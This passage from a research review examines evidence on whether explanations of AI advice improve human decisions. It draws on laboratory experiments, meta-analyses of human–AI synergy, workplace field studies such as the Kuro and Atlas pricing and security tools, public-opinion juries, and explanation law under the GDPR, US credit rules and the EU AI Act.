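Neither kind of explanation had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and both made people considerably slower. No group matched GPT-4's accuracy of 80%. With AI advice, the trained tutors were less accurate overall than the others because they more often overruled correct advice.

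Written reasons also made people accept more wrong answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors agreed with it 66% of the time if they saw only its answer and 75% if they also saw its reasons. For the other participants, the figures were 76% and 80%. People who had no AI gave the same wrong answers more than half the time, so much of what Chen and colleagues count as overreliance consists of mistakes that people would have made anyway.

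The most encouraging result for language models comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The other three each received GPT-4 output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

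Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

The format also affected how often the advice was right. GPT-4 diagnosed about 80% of the patients correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, while its first choice on the list of five was right for 65%. Part of the advantage of the step-by-step format may therefore come from better diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, the format still had an advantage. But when they kept only the patients for whom all three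 formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the patients for whom AI support mattered most.

The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, but their data support this only in part. When the diagnosis was wrong, about 30% of radiologists' answers matched it in the step-by-step group, compared with 25% to 31% in the bare-diagnosis group, so the reasoning did not help them reject errors. In the list group, 63% to 80% of answers matched wrong diagnoses. When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists in the step-by-step group gave the same answer about equally often whether the reasoning was correct (91%) or flawed (94%). If they had checked the reasoning closely,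 its flaws should have made them doubt the diagnosis more.

The experiment found an improvement over people working alone. It found no synergy, because even GPT-4, now an old model, did better by itself than every group of radiologists.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Meta-analyses pool many experiments and weight them by their precision. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed nine articles, most of which contained several comparisons. They calculated the effect of explained advice against two baselines:

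| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against people alone | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

The first row combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation, although Schemmer and colleagues describe it as a positive effect of explainable AI on performance. The second row separates the two, and the average contribution of the explanation is close to zero. Its interval still allows a small benefit or a slight harm. The effect also varies between experiments, and Schemmer and colleagues estimate that a new one could plausibly find anything from −0.59 to 0.74.

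The third possible baseline is the machine alone. In one experiment that Bansal and colleagues summarise, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 51.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With an AI and its explanations, they were right 74.6% of the time. But the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, more than 12 points better than people using it.

Reviews that count how often people with AI outperform people alone will therefore usually be favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. This comparison can be the right one for a hospital where a doctor must make the final diagnosis, but it cannot show whether the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or whether advice with an explanation helps more than advice without one.

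Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared human–AI combinations with the strictest baseline, whichever of the person or the machine did better alone. They analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (−0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

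People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one group of experiments with the same design, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, it becomes harder for the combination to beat both as AI systems overtake people on more tasks.

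The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost performance when people chose between fixed options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it was based on only 34 effects and was not significantly different from zero.

Giving participants explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by Schemmer and colleagues, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways, but the two results agree. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), a meta-analysis, agrees with both. It found that people performed better with explained advice, but the explanations were not the decisive reason. The estimated effect of explanations also varied with the studies' risk of bias, while the type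 of explanation hardly mattered.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their result gives good reason to expect little benefit in general from adding explanations to AI advice. Explanations may still help in particular settings, because results varied greatly between experiments and the analysis accounted for only some of that variation.

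### Learning from feedback

People can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out whether the advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

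Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback, again using the better of the person and the AI as the baseline:

| Condition | Effects | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All experiments, feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
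| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People who received explanations without feedback clearly did worse than the better partner, human or AI, working alone. When people received both, the estimated difference was positive, but its interval included zero. Feedback made no detectable difference for people who received no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check the AI's reliability.

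Their idea is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Adding other study characteristics to the analysis, one at a time, did not change the direction of the results, but unrecorded differences could still explain them.

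The estimates also don't show whether explanations helped when people had feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every review and found synergy with explanations, which fits Berger and colleagues' account. But they found just as much synergy when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. To separate the effects of feedback and explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups: feedback only, explanations only, both, and neither.

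People also learn from feedback only about the kinds of cases they see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the actual prices of ten practice apartments, but all ten had ordinary layouts. Participants could therefore learn that the model's predictions were usually good, but not that it failed when an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

Berger and colleagues looked at how people changed over time in three experiments with suitable data. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when the task offered useful clues about its reliability, but not otherwise. Such learning would be difficult at a bank, where a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have.

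### Tasks without enough information to decide

In some experiments, researchers may blame participants for mistakes they could not have avoided. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline argue that conclusions about people's biases in taking AI advice are too pessimistic. As Berger and colleagues describe the argument, many experiments give participants too little information for even an ideally rational person to identify the correct response.

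Participants in an experiment might have to predict whether borrowers will default, using a few facts about each borrower and a model's prediction. If nobody tells them how common defaults are, how accurate the model is, or how serious each kind of mistake is, they cannot work out when to follow the model. If they know that the model is right 80% of the time and that they are right 60% of the time, but have no way to tell which of its predictions are wrong, their best policy is to follow it every time. A researcher who counted each accepted error as overreliance would find overreliance in 20% of all cases, although the participants had made the best possible use of what they knew.

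Explanations could have helped these participants only if they supplied the missing clue. An experiment like this might therefore find no benefit from explanations because its task made a benefit impossible. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can check for this by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the advice alone and with both the advice and the explanation. If the two scores are the same, the explanation adds no information that could improve the decisions.

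The objection has less force against experiments in which participants could easily see a clue. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph, and people without AI identified it about half the time. With the AI's suggestion and an immediate explanation, only 8% did. Participants in the apartment experiments could see that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms, and a short warning was enough to make them adjust their estimates.

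## Field studies of AI systems in workplaces

Participants in a laboratory experiment usually see the machine's advice whether they want it or not, decide alone, and lose little if they get the answer wrong. An employee can choose not to open the system, ask a colleague what to do, or follow the advice and take the blame for the result. Field researchers can observe all of this but can rarely control it.

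Many field studies of AI in workplaces use Mark Ackerman's idea of a sociotechnical gap, the distance between what people need from a system in their work and what it can technically support. Ackerman, who studied software for people working in groups, described the gap in 2000. He thought designers could never close it permanently, because social life is fluid and nuanced while software is rigid. For example, a bank branch may let an experienced loan officer bend a rule that a trainee has to follow, and may revise this exception when the staff changes. A program that applies one rule to everybody cannot make such adjustments. Ackerman wanted designers to study the gap and build "first-order approximations", which are partial solutions with known drawbacks.

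### A pricing tool that sellers ignored

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a large technology company, under the pseudonym SalesCorp, that spent $5 million on Kuro, an AI system to recommend prices. A typical sale was worth between $500,000 and $2 million, and a price above the client's budget could lose the client for good. Kuro based its prices on data such as the client's past budget, its size and how long it had been a customer.

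Kuro had much of what explainable AI research recommends. It was 90% accurate, and next to each price it showed the three most important features and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. But only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those users found it useful.

The company recruited one of the researchers, who worked on the problem for about a year. Interviews and workshops turned up several reasons for the low use:

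- Newer sellers saw Kuro as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. Experienced sellers ignored it because they thought they knew better.
- Sellers did not know what to do with the numbers. One asked, "Confidence with respect to what?"
- The designers had pictured one seller working with one machine. In practice, a team of about five sellers of different ranks served each client, and they walked over to each other's desks to discuss prices.
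- Overruling Kuro meant audits and escalations, and junior sellers had no idea how far they could acceptably change a price.
- Sellers regarded the technical staff as "invaders" who wanted to automate their jobs.

The newer sellers illustrate Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since they trusted Kuro too much but did not rely on it at all. On a trust questionnaire, they might have looked like its keenest users. The audits also gave sellers a reason to ignore Kuro that was unrelated to how well they understood it. Sellers who opened it and disagreed faced extra paperwork, which they could avoid by never opening it. A clearer explanation of the price would not have removed that incentive.

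### Who did what, when and why

Sellers wanted to know how their colleagues had handled Kuro's recommendations. The researchers tried this with a shared spreadsheet, which sellers pinned in their team's chat channel. Whenever a recommendation was borderline, the seller entered the case number, whether they had accepted or rejected the price, and a tweet-length reason. The sheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and sellers started voting for the comments they found useful. The share of sellers using Kuro rose from 10% to 42%, even though they had to leave their normal software to use the sheet. The company then built the record into Kuro, beside the recommendation and the technical explanation, and use reached 87%.

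Ehsan and colleagues call this kind of information social transparency. It shows users who did what with the system's earlier advice, when, and why. At a bank, an entry might read: "Senior officer, 12 years' experience. Overruled a refusal in March. Applicant had just returned from parental leave, so last year's income was too low." A trainee who reads it learns about a weakness in the model's data and that the bank accepts this reason for overruling a refusal. Ehsan and Riedl's salesman, who lost a client by offering the recommended price, lacked such information.

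Unlike the explanations in the faithfulness tests, such an entry contains nothing about how the model computed its output. SalesCorp's sellers said they understood Kuro better once they could see its recommendations alongside colleagues' decisions. They may have better understood when to use it, but the researchers report no test of whether sellers could predict its prices or its mistakes.

### Six areas to investigate

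The researchers turned their experience into a framework for examining other systems. In a workshop at SalesCorp, 28 employees proposed 19 topics, decided that 19 were too many to be practical, and merged them into six:

| Side | Area | Example of a question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Data | How did the organisation collect the data? |
| Technical | Model | What is the model's intended use? |
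| Technical | Explanations | How does the system generate them? |
| Social | Trust | Where does trust in the system break down, and why? |
| Social | Actionability | What stops people from acting on the explanations? |
| Social | Values | Who is accountable when a person and an AI share a task? |

Investigators can start with any area of the framework and return to an area when they learn something new. The 28 employees were engineers, data scientists, product managers, executives, interface researchers and managers responsible for AI ethics. None were sellers, so sellers influenced the framework only indirectly, through the research on why they avoided Kuro.

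The framework also draws on a prototype that analysed consenting patients' Facebook posts for their mental-health clinicians. Clinicians worried about liability if the tool indicated that a patient was getting worse and they could not act. They also wanted to know why a colleague had used or disregarded a finding. For example, a therapist could not tell whether a psychiatrist treating the same patient had chosen to disregard a worsening trend or had overlooked it.

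Ehsan and colleagues then applied the framework at a cybersecurity company whose clients were mainly banks. The company had spent $10 million on Atlas, a system that helped analysts find network ports that people had opened and forgotten to close. Atlas was reportedly 92% accurate, but only about 2% of the workforce used it.

The researchers shadowed ten analysts for two weeks and then interviewed staff. Everyone knew the story of Julie (not her real name), who had lost her job after following Atlas's mistaken advice to close some ports. One of her colleagues asked why he should trust something with no "skin in the game".

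The model belonged to an outside vendor, and nobody at the company could inspect it. Its explanations came from a post-hoc method chosen because it needed no access to the model's workings. When senior managers heard this, they renegotiated the contract so that analysts carried less of the liability. Auditors pointed out that the developers could update the data every year, not every three years as they had assumed.

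The company also added a record of past decisions. Analysts chose to show each colleague's years of experience instead of their name. They also wanted to see whether each decision had removed the threat and when the data had last changed. Use rose to 93% within a month and averaged 94% over the next four months.

### What higher use can show

These increases are too large to dismiss, and they make it hard to argue that the employees simply disliked AI. But neither company had a control group, so the studies cannot establish how much of the increase came from social transparency. The cybersecurity company introduced the record of decisions along with new liability terms, revised training and a new policy on data updates. Analysts might have started using Atlas once they no longer expected to share Julie's fate, regardless of what the screen displayed. At SalesCorp, the close attention to whether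 sellers used Kuro could have raised the figure. The researchers also helped design the changes whose success they report.

A more serious limitation is that greater use does not show that decisions improved. Ehsan and colleagues give no figures for SalesCorp's revenue or lost clients, or for how often analysts closed the right ports. If sellers went from ignoring Kuro to accepting its bad prices along with its good ones, use would rise but the company might still lose money. Even the 90% accuracy is hard to interpret, because a company that sells at one price never finds out what the client would have paid at another.

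A record of colleagues' decisions can also spread mistakes. If a respected seller rejects a good recommendation and gives a persuasive reason, others may copy the decision. The cybersecurity company's version offers some protection because it includes the outcome, which gives analysts feedback. SalesCorp's version, as described, recorded the decision and the reason but not whether the client signed.

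To evaluate the framework, the researchers held a two-day workshop with 23 employees of the cybersecurity company, none of them analysts. Participants said it had exposed blind spots and improved relations between departments, but some complained that nobody knew who was responsible for each area. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they have tried the framework in only a few settings, and that in their cases the developers and the users worked for the same organisation.

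### Radiologists, scientists and developers

Other researchers have found similar problems without trying to fix them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a major US hospital where radiologists used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools were opaque, and radiologists sometimes dismissed results that could have helped them. But some made use of a tool that gave no reasons by re-examining the CT scan in light of its result when that result differed from theirs.

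Explanations are supposed to encourage this kind of checking, but these radiologists did it without them because they could read the scan themselves. A seller has no equivalent of the scan, since nothing on the screen can establish what a client is willing to pay. Whether an expert can check the advice independently may therefore matter more than whether the system provides an explanation.

Ethnographers, who observe people at work over long periods, have also studied breast cancer screening and the meetings in which hospital teams plan cancer treatment. They argue that research on trustworthy AI concentrates too much on one user and one system and overlooks organisational accountability. An explanation of a single prediction does not give a radiologist the same assurance as a colleague's reading of a scan, because the radiologist knows that the colleague has had the same training and will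 have to answer for a mistake.

Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, examined three AI projects during development. They used an older model of decision-support systems that distinguishes three possible mismatches, which the pneumonia case can illustrate:

- *Between the user and the AI model.* A doctor does not know that the model treats asthma as a sign of low risk.
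- *Between the AI model and reality.* Asthma does not in fact protect patients.
- *Between the user and reality.* A doctor has a mistaken belief about which patients are in danger.

Explaining the model addresses the first mismatch directly and may help people notice the other two. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that data scientists must explain the model to the experts, and the experts must explain their work to the data scientists, over several rounds. This would have helped at SalesCorp, where the designers had not understood that selling was teamwork. It fits the cybersecurity case less well. The analysts lacked knowledge about Atlas, but they understood who would bear the consequences of its mistakes, and only a change in the rules could alter that.

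In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reaches a similar view after studying scientists and the developers of their AI software. She concludes that explanation methods have not been effective in practice, and that experts first need training and regular contact with developers. Qualitative studies like these are good at finding causes that nobody thought to measure, but they cannot show how much each one matters.

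### A readable forecast and an unreadable one

Some researchers have run experiments inside companies, which lets them study real work with a comparison group. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at a fashion company where employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade.

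For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus data on promotions and holidays. Employees could not interpret the machine learning model, but they accepted its recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. When they overruled the simple formula, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less.

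The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees. When the simple formula recommended something surprising, employees made up a story about why it had gone wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees could not troubleshoot the machine learning model in this way, and they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The researchers believe that both factors were necessary for employees to accept its advice.

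The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of readability. The two models also used different information, although DeStefano and colleagues describe their performance as similar. A better test would have given employees the same recommendations with and without the formula that produced them, and told them the same thing about who built the model.

Tapestry's employees rejected good predictions, whereas people in the apartment-price experiments who could read a model's weights stayed too close to its bad ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the online participants knew little about apartment prices, while Tapestry's employees had enough experience to think of a convincing objection to almost any number. Reading the model did not help people tell its good advice from its bad advice in either case.

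Allen and Choudhury argue in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that experience makes people better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes but also more averse to its accurate advice, so people with moderate experience should work best with it. SalesCorp's veterans, who thought they knew better than Kuro, clearly show this aversion. The theory fits the newer sellers less well, because they also ignored Kuro, though for a different reason.

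Prior beliefs can also distort how people read an explanation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment in which explanations that listed important features led to confirmation bias. Decision-makers read the features as causes and used their prior beliefs to fill in what the explanation left out, which affected their confidence in some predictions more than in others. For instance, a loan officer who distrusts self-employed applicants may find a refusal more convincing when the explanation mentions self-employment, even if the model gave it little weight.

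### The same advice with a banker's name on it

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether people follow AI advice more when a professional backs it. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The advice came with no explanation of how the AI had reached it, so the experiment isolates the effect of the professional's backing, a social factor that studies of explanations usually leave out.

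In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw risk ratings from a neural network that predicted defaults with 73% accuracy, and then made final recommendations. These matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were about 3 points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bankers and the AI together therefore showed no sign of synergy, though with so few loans the test could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

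In the second stage, the researchers approached customers in two branches and gave them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers decided once without advice and again with it, and a lottery determined who would receive the payoff from one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 customers in three groups. One group received the AI's advice, and another received the advice of a banker who had worked with the AI. The third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

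Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when the advice came from the AI alone. Bankers had changed some of the advice, so the statistical analysis gives each version its own baseline. The estimate therefore depends on the four loans for which both groups received identical advice. Before adjustment, customers' final decisions on those loans matched the advice 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without. The effect was 21 points for risky loans and not statistically significant for the others.

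Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference, so customers apparently responded to the banker rather than to the idea that a person and a machine complement each other. In an online follow-up experiment, everyone received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude from both experiments that a banker's involvement works mainly by making people more comfortable with the advice rather than by making them think it is more accurate.

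The researchers also report that final payoffs were 45% higher with a banker involved. This figure comes from a logarithmic scale, on which total losses count very heavily, so it does not mean that customers had 45% more money. Suppose every decision leaves a customer with either €100 or nothing. Avoiding eight total losses in every 100 decisions would then appear as a gain of about 45%, but the average payoff might rise only from €85 to €93.

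Relying more on the advice helped these customers because it was right about seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt people if the AI were unreliable. The banker's name made the advice more persuasive without making it better, much as explanations did in several laboratory experiments.

### Where fieldwork and experiments disagree

In both the experiments and the field studies, showing people which features mattered was seldom enough to improve their decisions. The biggest difference is that many laboratory researchers have warned about people accepting wrong advice, while the employees of SalesCorp, Tapestry and the cybersecurity company mostly ignored or rejected advice that was usually good. This may be partly due to how researchers choose their cases, since a company is more likely to ask for help when nobody uses its system. It is probably also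 because mistakes at work have more serious consequences. Julie lost her job, while an online participant who accepts a wrong answer might lose a few pence.

The findings on confidence scores also differ. Bansal and colleagues' participants did well with a confidence score and no explanation, while SalesCorp's sellers could not make sense of theirs. Feedback after every review may have taught the participants how reliable a score of 90% was. Sellers get less feedback, because they close fewer deals and rarely find out whether a different price would have been better.

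A company could combine the strengths of both methods by introducing a change to some teams before others, in random order. SalesCorp could have given the built-in record of decisions to half of its sales teams first and compared their revenue and lost clients with those of the rest. It would have needed to randomise whole teams, because colleagues on the same team would share the notes. The cybersecurity company could also have counted how often analysts accepted right and wrong recommendations, with and without the record, because experts can check afterwards whether a port should have been closed. It would have needed to keep the liability rules the same for everyone.

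## What developers, the public and the law ask of explanations

Interviews, surveys and legal texts show which explanations people want or are owed, but not whether the explanations work. Researchers have often treated a wish for explanations as evidence that they help. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that link explainable AI to some aim, and sorted them by whether they had tested the link. For fairness, three publications had tested it and 31 had not. For legal compliance, none of the 35 publications had tested it.

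### Explanations for the people who build the models

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most explanations in use were for the organisations' own machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models, and that the people affected by a model's decisions rarely saw any. Engineers are the easiest audience to serve, because they can test a doubtful explanation by changing the model and running it again.

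Engineers can misread explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two common tools, SHAP and a package for additive models, and surveyed 197 others about them. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted. Some had to explain the system to other people, which takes more understanding than using it. The sample is too small to estimate what share of professionals want explanations. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts,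 and everyone they interviewed had a postgraduate degree.

Hoffman and colleagues expected to list the needs of each group, such as developers or users, but all except two of the participants had worked in more than one role. A developer who also trains users needs different information for each role. This complicates the approach of Langer and colleagues, who assigned aims to groups partly by common sense.

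In more recent interviews with users, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with information from an AI system. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the system's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. Each participant thought aloud while looking at a mock screen. The researchers identified 60 actions that relied on 12 kinds of information. Several of these actions took place away from the screen, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher, much as SalesCorp's sellers discussed prices at each other's desks.

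One doctor struggled to name any action they would take after seeing which variables the model used, and finally said, "I think I would trust the application more." Mansi and colleagues count this change of belief as an action, although more trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Their most useful proposal is for developers to write down what they expect users to do with each piece of information, and then check whether users do it. The interviews could not show this, because participants only said what they would do while looking at a non-interactive screen.

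Neither interview study covered who in a company receives explanations, so they cannot show whether the pattern Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020 has changed.

### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

Members of the public usually say they want explanations. In a British survey of about 4,000 adults, published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, only 10% agreed that making the most accurate AI decision matters more than explaining it. Another 26% thought AI should sometimes give an explanation even if this reduces accuracy, and 22% thought it always should. The most popular answer, at 31%, was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

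The question did not specify what the decision was about or how much accuracy an explanation would cost. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues supplied both in two citizens' juries, which they described in 2021. Each jury brought together 18 members of the UK public for five days to hear evidence and discuss it. The jurors then chose between three imaginary AI systems:

| System | Correct decisions | Explanation |
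|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 75% | Full |
| Random forest | 85% | Partial |
| Deep learning | 95% | None |

They voted separately on four uses. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, they favoured accuracy. For shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more.

The jurors' reasons help account for the difference. They supported accuracy because of the consequences of a wrong decision and because it could make services more efficient. They supported explanation because people could use it to learn and improve their prospects, and to find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation in both ways, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

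In seven studies with 2,475 participants, published in 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that non-experts valued interpretable AI across many applications, whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one. Participants considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing scarce resources. But when they had to give up accuracy to get interpretability, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

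This fits the juries' votes on kidneys, which are scarce and a matter of life and death, better than their votes on jobs and offenders, where the stakes are also high. The jurors had five days to think about bias and appeals, which may have led them to value explanation more. With only 36 jurors, the difference could also come from who happened to take part.

Across this research, people's general support for explanations is weak evidence of how much accuracy they would give up to get them. Someone who agrees in a survey that AI should explain itself "even if it reduces accuracy" might still object to 20 more wrong diagnoses in every 100.

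The explainable system offered to the juries was also 20 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Benchmarks on tabular data, which recruitment and criminal justice largely rely on, suggest a much smaller gap. A juror who rejected the expert system at 75% might have accepted an additive model at 93%. The votes are therefore weak support for using black boxes where an interpretable model is nearly as accurate.

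### A refused phone contract

European law requires some explanations whether or not the public would accept lower accuracy to get them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who is subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

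The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the Court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency sent her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information indicated that her credit was very good.

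An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

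The Court of Justice instead held that, however complex the system, CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because she could not be expected to follow either.

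The judges derived these requirements from the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible explanation about equal weighting is not enough if the agency calculated the score another way. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one behind the refusal. Companies can still use black boxes under the ruling, but they need a method that can describe the system's behaviour truthfully.

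The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. SHAP scores would be a poor substitute for such explanations.

### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

Dun & Bradstreet argued that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument, because it generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's secrets. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list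 of scores might.

This prevents a company from deciding for itself what counts as secret. It also means that an applicant may never see the evidence that her explanation is true and must rely on a judge or an official to examine it. The Vienna court had worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false ones without being caught. The ruling makes it possible to catch them, but only if someone pursues the case, as CK did for years in a dispute over €10 a month.

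The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B have required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. A lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, and it may not write only that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary advises against listing more than about four reasons and requires that they be factors the lender actually used. For a scoring system, the lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified. It need not explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. This would help her notice that the lender has her moving date wrong, but it would not tell her how long she must live at her address to qualify.

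### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Three of the law's articles concern explanations for different readers.

Article 13 requires the developer to make a system transparent enough that the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output.

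Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system in use be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets the person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

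In July 2026 the EU postponed two of the three. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

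| Provision | Who receives the explanation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, right of access | Person subject to a fully automated decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
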